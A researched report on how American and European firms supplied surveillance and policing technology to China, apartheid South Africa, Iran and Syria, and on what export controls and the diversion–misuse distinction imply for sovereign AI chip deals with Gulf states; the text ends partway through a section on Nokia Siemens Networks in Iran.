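# Western surveillance technology exports and their lessons for AI infrastructure deals with authoritarian governments

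## What surveillance exports, export controls and sovereign AI partnerships are

Surveillance technology exports are sales of equipment, software and services that help a state read people's messages, follow their movements or keep files on them. The buyers are foreign governments or companies close to them. Companies in the United States and Europe have made such sales for decades. Much of the equipment was ordinary. For example, the agencies behind China's Golden Shield, a national programme to computerise policing, bought the kinds of databases and servers that banks use. Export controls are laws that a government uses to decide which goods may leave the country and who may receive them.

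Since 2025 the US government has promoted much larger sales, under agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia for American companies to supply very large numbers of AI chips to data centres in the Gulf. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) added a third Gulf state and chip exports worth tens of billions of dollars. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) All three buyers are authoritarian governments, so the older trade in surveillance technology is worth studying alongside the new one.

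### How ordinary goods become part of a surveillance system

A dual-use item is a product with ordinary civilian uses that can also serve military, police or repressive purposes. The US government's definition is narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* applies the term to goods with civil applications that also have military, terrorism or weapons-of-mass-destruction applications, and does not include policing. The omission has limited legal effect because the EAR also cover purely civilian goods, but it gives a fair idea of which dangers the system's designers had in mind.

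Many of these technologies have both civilian and surveillance uses. Telephone companies need routers to forward data between networks, and these routers often include lawful interception, a built-in function that lets authorities copy a target's communications. The United States and most European countries require operators to have it. Deep packet inspection equipment reads the content of internet traffic as well as its addresses, so it can detect malware for a network operator or banned phrases for a censor. A database can hold records of patients or suspects. AI chips perform many multiplications at once, and the arithmetic is the same whether the model being trained looks for tumours or for faces in a crowd.

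Each of these is only one part of a surveillance system. A system that recognises faces in the street, for example, needs cameras, a model that turns each face into a string of numbers, and a set of named faces, which in practice often means the photographs a state already holds for identity cards. It also needs servers to compare the street faces with the named ones, and a database that links each match to a file. Finally, it needs police officers with orders to act on the matches, and the harm happens when they do, especially if no judge can stop them. The company that makes the servers may know nothing about the other parts, but the contractor that assembles the system knows about nearly all of them.

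The U.S. Department of State's *Draft U.S. Government Guidance for the Export of Hardware, Software and Technology* (2019) defines items with "intended or unintended surveillance capabilities" to include parts and know-how. Its examples range from spyware to body-worn cameras and specialised computer vision chips. It advises exporters to be wary of any item that could help build or configure a system with a known record of abuse.

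*Comments US State Department Draft Guidance Export Surveillance Technology* (2019), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, objects that the word "surveillance" has negative implications and describes how a customer uses a product more than the product itself. It also argues that the guidance should not restrict exports unnecessarily. The objection to the word is weak for spyware but largely right for routers and servers. Exporters of such equipment have to examine the customer, because the product itself gives little indication of how it will be used. The State Department published the final guidance in September 2020, and compliance was voluntary. *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, says the guidance would particularly help companies whose sales need no government authorisation.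 Much ordinary computing hardware is exported without such authorisation.

### How the United States judges an export

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale or transfer abroad. Most American exports don't need one, and the exporter usually determines whether one is required. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* starts with what the item is and where it is going, then covers who will receive it, what they will do with it and what else they do.

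In a hypothetical sale, the interior ministry of a country under no embargo orders 400 servers with AI chips from an American manufacturer. A local reseller will deliver them. The ministry issues passports and also commands the police, and it says in the contract that the servers are for passport applications.

The manufacturer first looks for the servers on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of items that the government controls because of what they are. William & Mary's staff guide, *Dept. of Commerce Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, gives ten categories, including computers, telecommunications and sensors. Every entry has a code and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. Crime-control items, such as fingerprint equipment, are on the list because police can use them for repression. Anything that matches no entry falls into a residual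 class, EAR99. Companies may classify their goods themselves or ask BIS to do it, but a wrong classification does not remove the duty to get a licence. The EAR also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, and some made with American technology.

Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination. The Country Chart lists countries down one side and reasons for control along the top, and an X in a cell means that the sale needs a licence unless an exception applies. The same server may therefore need a licence for one country but not for its neighbour. The chart does not apply to EAR99 goods.

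Checks still apply to the end user, the person or organisation that finally uses an exported item. The US Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. It covers only organisations that officials have already noticed. In 2024 the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that BIS had listed Tianjin Phytium, a Chinese supercomputing firm involved in weapons programmes, only after a *Washington Post* exposé. Other rules require a licence for particular uses, chiefly in weapons of mass destruction, military intelligence and the making of advanced chips.

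A US-person control restricts what Americans may do for a foreign buyer, even when they ship no American product. The restricted support can include servicing, financing and negotiation. In the May 2026 text of the regulations, the control covers weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so it would not normally apply to an American engineer who maintains a police database.

If the Country Chart shows an X for the 400 servers, the manufacturer must apply for a licence unless a licence exception applies. An exception is a standing rule that lets a controlled item be exported without an individual licence if the sale meets set conditions. BIS advises exporters to check the broadest exceptions first, and they don't have to use the strictest one available. Exceptions can override licence requirements that come from the list and the chart, but generally not restrictions based on a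 forbidden end user, a forbidden use or an embargo.

If no licence exception applies, the manufacturer applies to BIS for a licence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review the application. If the agencies disagree, it goes to a committee whose chair, a BIS official, decides most cases. A department that objects can appeal as far as the President. Human rights are considered during this review, which covers only sales that need a licence. In its answers to exporters' questions, BIS (2023) told applicants to attach a letter with relevant human rights information and referred them to the State Department's annual country reports.

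The manufacturer also doesn't have to find out much about the ministry on its own. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, an exporter that has noticed no warning sign may rely on what the customer tells it. Exporters must not deliberately avoid bad news, and they must investigate any warning sign that appears. The guidance lists examples of these "red flags" under a heading about unlawful diversion, including a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers and a buyer who declines routine installation. None of the 29 examples listed in May 2026 concerns a customer that is who it claims to be and intends to use the goods against its own citizens. The interior ministry has a real passport office, has placed a sensible order and wants the servers installed properly, so it raises no red flag.

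Other governments have similar export controls. The 42 member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, in force since 1996, keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods, which each member enforces through its own law. The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation sets common licensing rules for all its member states. It can also require a licence for unlisted cyber-surveillance items if they may be used for internal repression.

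### The layers of a sovereign AI partnership

A sovereign AI partnership is an agreement in which foreign companies and governments help a state build AI computing capacity on its own territory. The degree of sovereignty varies. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) places countries on a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) bases sovereignty on operational control, meaning a state's ability to observe the system, make decisions about it and act on them. By that standard, a country could own a data centre outright and still have little sovereignty over it. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth Making in the AI Race* suggests that the big technology companies, including the chip designer NVIDIA, have turned the idea into a product, "sovereignty as a service".

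Descriptions of the layers vary with the interests of whoever writes them. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, often describes a five-layer cake. In NVIDIA's *'Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'* it spans energy, computing infrastructure, models and applications, while in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of a keynote speech it starts at "land, power, and shell". The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export-promotion agency, leaves out land and power but includes data pipelines and cybersecurity. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) explains that groups of companies bidding to join the agency's AI export programme with a standing offer should be able to deliver every layer.

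Dividing a data centre into land and power, chips, cloud operator, models and customers helps show who could do harm with it and who could prevent that harm. The host state normally provides the land and power, and can close the building or send officers into it. American export licences apply most directly to the chips, though a chip designer ordinarily has little control over a chip once it is in the customer's rack. The cloud operator runs the machines, opens accounts, allots computing time, keeps the logs and can cut a customer off. A model's developer can refuse some requests if it runs the model itself, but mostly cannot if the customer holds a copy. Customers may be ministries, local firms or companies on another continent, and many will have only remote access, meaning they use computing power over a network without possessing the chips.

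The same company or state can hold several layers, and the mix varies considerably. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, calls the Gulf arrangements a hybrid form of sovereignty, in which the host government pays for and houses the infrastructure while American firms often keep control of cloud operations, chip supply or models. Amazon is to run the cloud at one planned Saudi site, and a state-owned Saudi company is to run NVIDIA's chips at another. According to Chavez, Washington makes such deals to keep the Gulf on American instead of Chinese technology, to open markets for chips and cloud services, and to draw Gulf capital into American AI.

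### Diversion and misuse by the buyer

Diversion means passing an exported item to someone who is not authorised to have it. For example, the reseller would be diverting servers if it delivered 300 of the 400 to the ministry and sent the other 100, under a false label, to a military laboratory in a third country.

Now suppose that all 400 servers arrive. A year later an American inspector finds every one in the ministry's basement with its serial number intact. Passport applications take up a tenth of the capacity. The ministry uses the rest to compare footage of a demonstration with the passport photographs, and the police are detaining people from the resulting list. This is misuse by the buyer, meaning that the customer itself uses an exported item for repression. An inspection would have exposed the missing servers in the first story, but here the inspector finds nothing wrong, and a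 better lock on the server room would only protect the ministry's system.

American arms transfers, which fall under separate laws, provide some evidence that the gap is real. Those laws recognise violations of purpose, transfer and security, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The first corresponds to misuse by the buyer and the second to diversion. Yet the Pentagon's monitoring programme, Golden Sentry, verifies that recipients still have the equipment and keep it secure, and Pentagon officials told GAO for *Northern Triangle* (2022) that it is not designed to verify how recipients use it. To learn of misuse, the officials relied mainly on reports from third parties.

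The auditors' main example was a set of 220 Jeeps, which are civilian vehicles. The United States gave them to Guatemala between 2013 and 2018 for joint police and army units that fought drug trafficking. On several occasions between 2018 and 2021, Guatemalan officials allegedly used some of them for other purposes, and in one case the Pentagon concluded that the aim had been to intimidate US embassy staff. The law under which the Pentagon supplied the Jeeps did not require monitoring. A count of the vehicles would have shown little anyway, because Guatemala's government was the intended recipient and a Jeep, much like a server, has no harmful feature for an inspector to find.

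Misuse is also harder to define than whether a shipment went to a third country, which is a question of fact. Whether a government has abused what it bought depends on which uses were legitimate. When an arms agreement doesn't specify any, American law accepts internal security as a legitimate purpose, and a government that jails demonstrators will say it did so for internal security.

The word "diversion" is often used both for passing technology to an unauthorized user and for misuse by the approved buyer. The majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, for example, wanted officials to presume that all Chinese entities will "divert" technology to military or surveillance uses. It had a reason, since Chinese law may oblige a civilian company to hand technology to the state, which would be diversion in the strict sense. But a Chinese police bureau that buys servers openly and uses them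 itself has not diverted them.

A firm on the Entity List could get around export controls by renting remote access to the ministry's servers. Checking serial numbers would not detect this, because the servers never move. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported a new rule that restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. Euronews' *US clamps down on chip 'loophole' in foreign access to advanced chips* (2026) describes the rule as closing a gap in the controls, but the concern is still that the wrong party gets the computing power. The conditions that Chavez expected in Gulf chip licences mostly address the same concern. They would bar Chinese technology and personnel and require logging, audits and American inspection rights. The logs and audits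 could also reveal misuse by the buyer, provided that they record what customers run and somebody checks for it.

Diversion and misuse also have different legal consequences for the seller. Diversion breaks the export rules, and an exporter who knowingly goes ahead with it breaks them too. Misuse by an authorised buyer may not break any export rule. People who say that police tracked or detained them with Western equipment have therefore tried to sue the companies for aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping someone else commit a wrong. Those suits depend largely on how much the company knew about its customer.

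## How American computers and software became part of China's police systems

China is the best-documented case of a government that built its police systems partly with foreign equipment, and the documents contain much about what the sellers knew. In September 2025 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, published the results of a three-year investigation. Its Beijing reporter, Dake Kang (2025), concluded in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* that American companies had "to a large degree" designed and built China's surveillance state. The evidence is strong for IBM, particularly around 2009, but much weaker for some companies whose products the police could have bought from any reseller.

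### The plan for the Golden Shield

Before it had computers, the Communist Party kept track of people through workplaces, household registration and secret political dossiers, which worked best when people stayed where they were. According to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, market reforms after 1979 led large numbers of people to move, and the protests of 1989 convinced the leadership that it needed better surveillance. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, proposed the Golden Shield in 1998.

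Much of the plan would have been familiar to European police. *China's Surveillance State* (Weber and Ververis, 2021) describes a first phase, complete by 2006, that linked the police at national, provincial and city level and created eight national databases, covering the population, border crossings, vehicles and drivers, police officers, fugitives, offenders, stolen cars and national security. In 2003 the ministry adopted "intelligence-led policing", a method that British police had pioneered in the 1990s. But China had no independent courts or free press to stop the police from using the same files against political opponents.

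In November 2000, about 300 companies from more than 16 countries attended the Security China 2000 trade show in Beijing. The Golden Shield was a central feature, and a Communist Party security commission was among the organisers. Walton (2001) warned in *China's Golden Shield*, a report for a Canadian human rights institute, that the police planned to link a database covering every citizen with cameras, face recognition and internet monitoring.

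The companies came because the market was enormous. China was buying more than $20 billion of telecommunications equipment a year, about a quarter of the world total, and a vendor that stayed away would have lost orders to its rivals. Many people in the West also expected trade to loosen one-party rule, as Sophie Richardson of Human Rights Watch recalled in Axios' *How U.S. tech powers China's surveillance state* (2018). But from 2001, companies selling to the Chinese police could read in Walton's report what the police intended to build.

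### Routers and the filter on foreign websites

The best-known part of the system blocks foreign websites. Weber and Ververis treat this "Great Firewall" as a branch of the Golden Shield. A router looks up the destination address of each packet of data in a table that lists where to send it. In 2001 China's five main networks reached the rest of the world only through official gateways, so whoever controlled the tables there could discard traffic addressed to the BBC or Human Rights Watch. Every router has such a table, so this kind of blocking requires no special surveillance product.

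Traffic was already growing too fast for the gateways, and Walton expected the authorities to move the filtering closer to each user. He saw Nortel, then one of Canada's largest companies, as an important foreign partner. Nortel's $10 million fibre network in Shanghai included a firewall that could monitor individual subscribers.

Cisco, the American maker of routers and switches, has drawn more criticism. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) cited a study of internet filtering that suggested Cisco may have designed a firewall specifically for China. Cisco told Axios that it had never tailored its products for any market and that it sold the same ones in China as everywhere else.

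Cisco's sales effort is better documented than its engineering. In documents leaked to the press in 2008, the company treated the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity and quoted a Chinese official who called Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned by Beijing, an "evil cult". In a presentation from the same year, which Kang reviewed, Cisco claimed that its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. Cisco's statement about tailoring could still be true, because a standard product that detects malware can also look for banned texts. But the presentation makes it hard to believe that nobody at the company had thought about this use. Falun Gong followers sued Cisco, which disputes their allegations and warns that such cases could expose American firms to lawsuits over legal exports of off-the-shelf goods.

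### IBM, Huadi and the second phase

A second phase of the Golden Shield began in 2008 or 2009. It was meant to let the three levels of police share their records, to bring in data from businesses such as hotels, and to put the results on a police map.

AP's documents include classified blueprints from Huadi, a state-owned subsidiary of China's biggest missile contractor. According to Kang, IBM worked with Huadi in 2009 on predictive policing, or searching records for people who seem likely to commit a crime or join a protest. The two companies also worked on a national fingerprint database and on intelligence systems used by the army and China's secret police, including one for counterterrorism. One Huadi blueprint contains the words "Consolidate Communist Party rule", and its databases were meant to track hundreds of thousands of people online.

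If the blueprints describe IBM's role correctly, IBM helped decide how the parts of the system would fit together, so it knew far more about the system than a company that only ships servers would.

IBM told AP that any dealings it may have had with Chinese agencies were "old, stale interactions" and that it had not contemplated misuse "decades ago". The dates don't fit this very well, because IBM did not suspend business with Huadi until 2019. Weber and Ververis also found a 2018 Facebook post by IBM Hong Kong about a partnership in which Aisino, Huadi's parent company, would resell IBM systems.

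IBM said it never sold a "fingerprinting-specific product or technology" to the Chinese government "in violation of US law". Fingerprint equipment is a crime-control item under the EAR, but a general-purpose database usually isn't, so IBM could have supplied the database behind a fingerprint system without contradicting its statement.

IBM, Oracle and the Californian mapping company Esri sold hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of software for the police map in 2009, according to the Associated Press's *Detailed findings from AP investigation*. Police in the southern city of Zhongshan used their map to record streets, tunnels, caves and even lamp posts, so that officers would know the ground before an operation. Such maps also alert police when a blacklisted Uyghur, Tibetan or dissident leaves a set area, which can be a province, a county or sometimes a village. Esri denied involvement.

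### Joining the records in Xinjiang

In July 2009 hundreds of people died in riots in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. Three engineers who then worked for the regional government told Kang that officials blamed the police for missing the warning signs. The police and data systems already ran on IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products, as Kang confirmed from government contracts, but the databases were not connected to each other. The government set out to combine them with records from banks, railways and phone companies. It also demanded information on suspects' relatives going back three generations.

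China's national identity number makes it fairly easy to merge records from different sources. People must show their identity card for many services, so a person's train tickets and phone account usually carry the same number. Software can then combine everything under that number into one file. The hard part is getting banks and phone companies to hand over their records, and a government that can order them to has an advantage over any commercial data broker.

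IBM sought the work with a pamphlet in August 2009 that cited the riots and promised to help the government "ensure urban safety and stability". In 2011 it acquired i2, a program that police use to chart the links between people, calls and payments, and it licensed a Shanghai firm called Landasoft to sell i2 to the Chinese police. Landasoft then produced its own version, and one of its project managers wrote in a leaked email that "the platform is developed based on i2". IBM says that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014. In autumn 2015 Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police, and its software powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the system that flagged people for detention.

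By this account, the software behind the mass detentions was a copy supplied by a company that IBM had already dropped. The Associated Press also reported, from leaked emails, that IBM's agents in China sold the original i2 to Xinjiang police. IBM says it has no record of any sale to the Public Security Bureau in Xinjiang and that it has prohibited sales to police there since 2015. The emails and IBM's statement may both be accurate, because a company that sells through agents has records of its sales to the agents but may have none of the final customers.

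Human Rights Watch named different suppliers in 2019. It used procurement notices to trace the IJOP to a subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, and found that another CETC company had developed the phone app officers used with it. Landasoft may have been a subcontractor, which would reconcile the two accounts.

### Scores, alerts and detention

Police in Xinjiang gathered much of their information about residents by going from house to house. The authorities opened more than 7,000 police outposts and recruited nearly 100,000 officers, who collected addresses, fingerprints and face scans. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officers' app and had the Berlin security company Cure53 analyse it. Officers used the app to file details such as a person's exact height and the colour of their car. The system flagged people who used a phone registered in someone else's name, consumed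 more electricity than "normal" or left their home district without police permission. It also treated 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. The researchers had no password, so they could learn what the app looked for but could not see the data on the police servers.

Officials also filled in a form for each resident, and many of them used it to calculate a score. Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Population Data Collection Forms* explains the method. Everyone starts with 100 points and loses 10 for each of these:

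- being Uyghur
- being between 15 and 55 years old
- being unemployed
- holding a passport
- praying every day
- having religious knowledge
- having visited any of 26 listed countries
- having overstayed a visa
- having contacts abroad
- teaching one's children at home

A score of 80 or more means "trustworthy", 50 to 70 means "normal", and 40 or less means "untrustworthy".

A 30-year-old Uyghur therefore has 80 points at most. If she holds a passport, once visited a listed country, overstayed her visa and still telephones a friend there, she loses another 40 points and is rated "untrustworthy", even if she has a job and never prays. Radio Free Asia's *China Launches Racial Profiling Campaign to Assess Uyghurs' Security Risk* reports the case of an 85-year-old man who was too old to lose points for his age but still fell to 50, partly because he was Uyghur, held a passport and prayed daily.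 The Xinjiang government told AP that it does not target any particular ethnic group, but the form contradicts this by deducting points for being Uyghur.

The score is simple subtraction that a clerk could do by hand. The computers mattered more for collecting the records and giving officials names. The form also had a separate box for people the IJOP had already flagged. Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher who now lives in the Netherlands, told Kang that in 2017 she watched a local official click a button marked "Push Alert" in a Landasoft program. The screen filled with the names of people who, the official explained, faced detention and interrogation. In one week that year, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and police detained most of them.

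The technology worked badly. Landasoft's engineers rushed to fix a bug so that hundreds of people whom the software had labelled high-risk could go free, and a former officer found that cameras often misidentified people. But superiors told officers that "computers cannot lie", and former officers and administrators described arrest quotas. An official with a quota to fill has little reason to question a false match. Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, was flagged after visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss assumed the flag was a mistake until he found her name in the IJOP, and police then took her to a camp. Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates that up to one million people were held in Xinjiang's political education camps.

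Elsewhere in China the police concentrate on "key persons", the official term for blacklisted people. The Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province, are trying to petition the central government over the seizure of their land. The authorities receive their train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, messages and calls. The family has tried to reach Beijing about 20 times in recent years, and men have often seized them before they left. In September 2025 two of them were each sentenced to more than a year in prison, their relative Yang Caiying said in Associated Press' *Lawmakers and activists call for action after AP reveals US tech role* (2025).

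### What the other companies supplied

American companies were by far the largest foreign suppliers to the Chinese police, although Japanese, German and South Korean firms also sold to them. The table covers six American companies besides Cisco and IBM, based on the findings of Kang and the Associated Press. Its third column contains some of the clearest evidence that each company knew who would use its products.

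| Company | What it supplied | Evidence that it knew | What it told AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Database software for police systems, including in Xinjiang | Its 2009 sale of software for the police map | No comment on the record |
| Dell, with its then subsidiary VMware | Cloud software and storage for police, and for bodies that gave police data, in Tibet and Xinjiang, as late as 2022 | Dell's 2019 advertisement for a police laptop with "all-race recognition" | Dell does "rigorous due diligence" on export controls. VMware's new owner, Broadcom, made no comment on the record |
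| HP | Technology for comparing fingerprints | Its own 2013 statement that it sold "digital fencing" to police | No response |
| Microsoft | Server and database software, including in Xinjiang, and software for police DNA records | Little in public. Landasoft opened its 2018 cloud account through a self-service website | It found no evidence that it "knowingly sold technology to the military or police" for Golden Shield updates |
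| Intel | Processors, AI functions for cameras, and work on fingerprint readers | 2019 marketing material about testing a fingerprint reader with a city police bureau | It follows export controls and would "act swiftly" on credible evidence of misuse |
| Nvidia | Chips for AI cameras and for training software that recognises people by their walk | A post, from 2013 or later, about a police institute that used its chips for surveillance research | It makes no surveillance systems and does not work with police in China |

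Landasoft was also a customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2018. AWS said that the firm used very little computing power for a short time, and did not use it for the software involved in the Xinjiang crackdown.

Some of these sales reveal almost nothing about the seller's intentions. Police forces all over the world use Windows. Weber and Ververis found a 2015 specification for a police command centre in Zhongshan that named an Nvidia GeForce 605, a basic graphics card for desktop computers. It has little in common with the chips companies use to train face-recognition models, although both count as Nvidia products in a police system.

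Advertising is better evidence, because the companies chose the words. In 2016 Dell boasted on the Chinese social network WeChat that its services had helped the internet police in "cracking down on rumormongers". Seagate, which makes hard drives, wrote there in 2022 that its drives for AI video systems could help the police to "control key persons". The biotechnology company Thermo Fisher advertised DNA kits to the Chinese police as suited to "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans" until AP asked about it in August 2025. The company replied that the kits cannot distinguish between specific ethnic groups.

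Head offices in the United States may never have read some of this material, and it would be natural for sales staff in China to borrow their customers' vocabulary to win orders. That would be a reasonable excuse for one post, but it is a weaker excuse for a company like IBM, whose staff pitched to officials around China and which held a conference in Beijing to promote i2 as late as 2018.

Police also bought the same tools to investigate economic crime, a purpose most governments would approve of. In a December follow-up, Kang (2025) reported that IBM had sold i2 to the bureau responsible for these investigations, which also bought Oracle and Microsoft software. A slideshow that seems to date from 2018 promoted i2 as a way to flag officials by the value of their own and their families' assets. China punished almost 900,000 officials in 2024, nearly five times as many as in 2012.

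Li Chuanliang, a former vice mayor who had signed contracts for American technology, was one of the people the authorities hunted. Beijing accuses him of corruption worth about $435 million. Li denies the criminal charges and says the government is punishing him for criticising it. The authorities identified and detained more than 40 of his friends, relatives and associates, in some cases by using face recognition to find their taxi drivers. A seller would have had trouble telling from the order whether the bureau wanted i2 to pursue embezzlers or critics, and Beijing often describes the same person as both. IBM sold the i2 business in 2022 and says it has "robust processes" for responsible use.

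### How good the evidence is

According to Kang's *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*, the investigation drew on thousands of pages of classified blueprints and ledgers that a whistleblower took out of China, more than 20,000 internal Landasoft emails and a Landasoft database. The magazine ChinaFile gave AP more than 4,000 procurement notices, and reporters collected hundreds of marketing documents, often from the companies themselves. They also interviewed more than 100 engineers, executives, officials and police officers. Reporters checked phone numbers and other details in the leaks against public records, and three outside experts judged the classified papers authentic. In the replies Kang quotes, no company calls a document a forgery.

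Both large leaks reached AP through anonymous intermediaries, so outsiders cannot trace where the files have been. A blueprint describes what Huadi and IBM planned, but other evidence is needed to establish what they installed and whether it worked. For Xinjiang, that evidence comes from a leaked copy of Landasoft's software and interviews with 16 former officers, officials and engineers.

Procurement notices are good evidence that a product was part of a police system but often poor evidence of who sold it. One notice that Weber and Ververis collected, from the city of Luoyang, only requires a new system to be compatible with Oracle, Microsoft and IBM products. They infer that the police already had these products, which is likely but not certain. They also say it is hard to estimate what share of Chinese police technology is American.

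Kang's "billions of dollars" combines sales to the police, other government bodies and surveillance companies, while the leaked ledger records tens of millions of dollars for upgrades to the Golden Shield.

The companies' strongest defence is that the sales were legal. IBM and the others that replied said they had complied with US export controls, and Kang's December article states that none of the sales it describes violated US sanctions. The defence is probably right for ordinary computers and software, because the 1989 US ban on police equipment for China does not cover general-purpose products. Four lawyers told Kang that some of the sales might have gone against at least the spirit of the law. Raj Bhala, a trade-law specialist at the University of Kansas, spoke only of "possible" violations and said he would need more facts. The Associated Press' *US government allowed and even helped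 US firms sell tech* (2025) reported in October that Washington had assisted some of this trade, which makes it harder to treat the companies as rogues.

In response to the reports, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said that Congress would probably have to subpoena the companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for stronger export controls. The series won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for international reporting (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Dake Kang, Garance Burke, Byron Tau, Aniruddha Ghosal and Yael Grauer*, 2026).

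### After 2019

American sales slowed considerably from 2019, after public outrage over Xinjiang and sanctions that included adding police bureaus there to the Entity List. Sanctions also ended Nvidia's and Intel's work with China's three biggest surveillance companies. In 2020 the United States restricted exports of some mapping software. Other companies withdrew in part. Thermo Fisher, for example, stopped selling its kits in Xinjiang in 2021 and in Tibet in 2024, but it still promotes them to police in the rest of China.

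By then Chinese suppliers could do much of the work. Weber and Ververis describe police networks and servers from Huawei and H3C, and Chinese firms that make products ranging from command software to internet filters. The number of surveillance cameras in China rose from about 30 million in 2013 to 416 million in 2021. Chinese companies also began to sell abroad what they had developed at home. Weber and Ververis found Huawei equipment for monitoring and filtering internet traffic in 69 countries, and evidence of its use for censorship in 17 of them.

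Databases and processors have been harder to replace. Engineers told Kang that even in Xinjiang, where officials favoured Chinese hardware, foreign software was irreplaceable because it performed well and worked with the American-built systems already in place. A police force with twenty years of records in an Oracle database has also written its other programs to work with that database, so changing suppliers means rewriting those programs and risking the data. In 2020 the Beijing police were still using Oracle Database 10g and Windows 2003 servers, both many years old.

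Chinese equipment often contains American parts. A 2021 project to maintain a conference system for the police of Hami, a city in Xinjiang, involved servers from the Chinese company H3C that used Intel Xeon processors. The Hami police were already on the Entity List. A conference system is relatively harmless, but the servers that run a detention database could use the same processors.

As of September 2025, contracts to maintain IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products were still common in Chinese police departments. Third parties often hold these contracts, so the American manufacturer may have no dealings with the police. Contracts from 2025 cover IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco and Seagate equipment in the police systems that track the Yang family. The database in those systems runs on Oracle and VMware software.

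## Telephone and internet monitoring equipment sold to other governments

IBM managed the "Book of Life", apartheid South Africa's central population register, from 1967 to 1983, long before it sought work in Xinjiang. The register assigned a racial category to everyone the state did not class as African. In the 1970s officials often classified children at birth, using their parents' answers to the 1951 census. *The Book of Life* (2014), a history of the register, describes how the test of race changed from acceptance by a community in the early 1950s to descent, which a clerk could look up, by the late 1960s.

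IBM defended itself by saying that the register did not cover the black population, but sorting other South Africans by race was part of apartheid too. IBM had reportedly also bid to computerise the pass system, which controlled where black people could live and work (Multinational Monitor, 1982). The British firm ICL won that contract. Victims' groups alleged in a complaint filed in New York that ICL's network held the fingerprints and personal details of 16 million people (allAfrica, *IBM, ICL Accused of Apartheid Collaboration*, 2002). Smaller American manufacturers supplied at least four computers to the regional boards that administered the permits.

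Edwards and Hecht argue in *History and the Technopolitics of Identity* that computers served the apartheid state as both tools and symbols, and that foreign campaigners fought over them for both reasons. The size of a protest is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular machine mattered. The same caution applies to the equipment for capturing people's conversations that European companies later sold to Iran, Libya and Syria.

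### How lawful interception works

To listen to a mobile phone, the police send the operator an order, which in most democracies a judge or minister must have approved. An employee types the number into a management system. From then on the switch, the computer that connects calls, sends a copy of every call to or from that number down a second line. The original call goes through as usual, so neither caller notices anything.

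The duplicate goes to a mediation device, which converts the output of different manufacturers' switches into one format and adds details such as the time and the other party's number. It then goes to the monitoring centre, a set of servers and screens, normally on police premises, where officers store the calls and listen to them.

European and international telecommunications bodies publish standards that let one company's switch work with another's monitoring centre. Syria's network used equipment from several companies. *Open Season* (2016), an investigation by the British campaign group Privacy International, found that the German company Utimaco sold an interception management system to Siemens Syria for €1.179 million in August 2004. The system served the parts of the network that Nokia Siemens Networks and Huawei had built, while the parts built by the Swedish company Ericsson used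 Ericsson's own interface.

Conventional interception has some built-in limits. The police must specify a phone number before the switch copies anything, and the operator's staff see each request. But the equipment works the same way whether or not a judge has approved the order.

### What deep packet inspection adds

A router needs only a packet's address, but a deep packet inspection probe also examines the contents. It receives a copy of everything on a line, works out which packets belong together, identifies the result as an email, a web page or a chat, and compares it with a list of rules. A rule can be a person's email address or a word. Qosmos, a French maker of these probes, said they could reconstruct everything that happens on an internet user's screen.

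With mass interception equipment, police can search for a word and find the people who wrote it, so they no longer need to start with a suspect. Statewatch's *French firm Amesys criticised for selling to Gaddafi's Libya* records that the French company titled a 2008 sales presentation "From Lawful to Massive Interception". Encryption defeats much of this monitoring, but most webmail was sent unencrypted in those years.

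A probe also works without the operator's staff. When Syria's state telecommunications company asked for bids in 2007, it specified that the targets, the internet providers, and even the managers of the data networks should be unable to detect the monitoring. Bypassing the operator removes the only outside party that could have counted the surveillance requests or objected to them.

### Nokia Siemens Networks in Iran

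Nokia Siemens Networks, a joint venture between Finland's Nokia and Germany's Siemens, sold a product called the Monitoring Centre to Iran's state telephone company in the second half of 2008. The company sold the division responsible to a German investment firm in March 2009, according to GreenNet's *Hi tech helps Iranian monitoring*, a copy of a BBC report. The sale to Iran attracted far more attention that June, when Iran's authorities declared President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad re-elected and at least 17 people died in the unrest that followed. Al Arabiya's *Iran can monitor calls with Nokia technology* describes a boycott petition claiming that the technology had helped Iran monitor phones and read emails.

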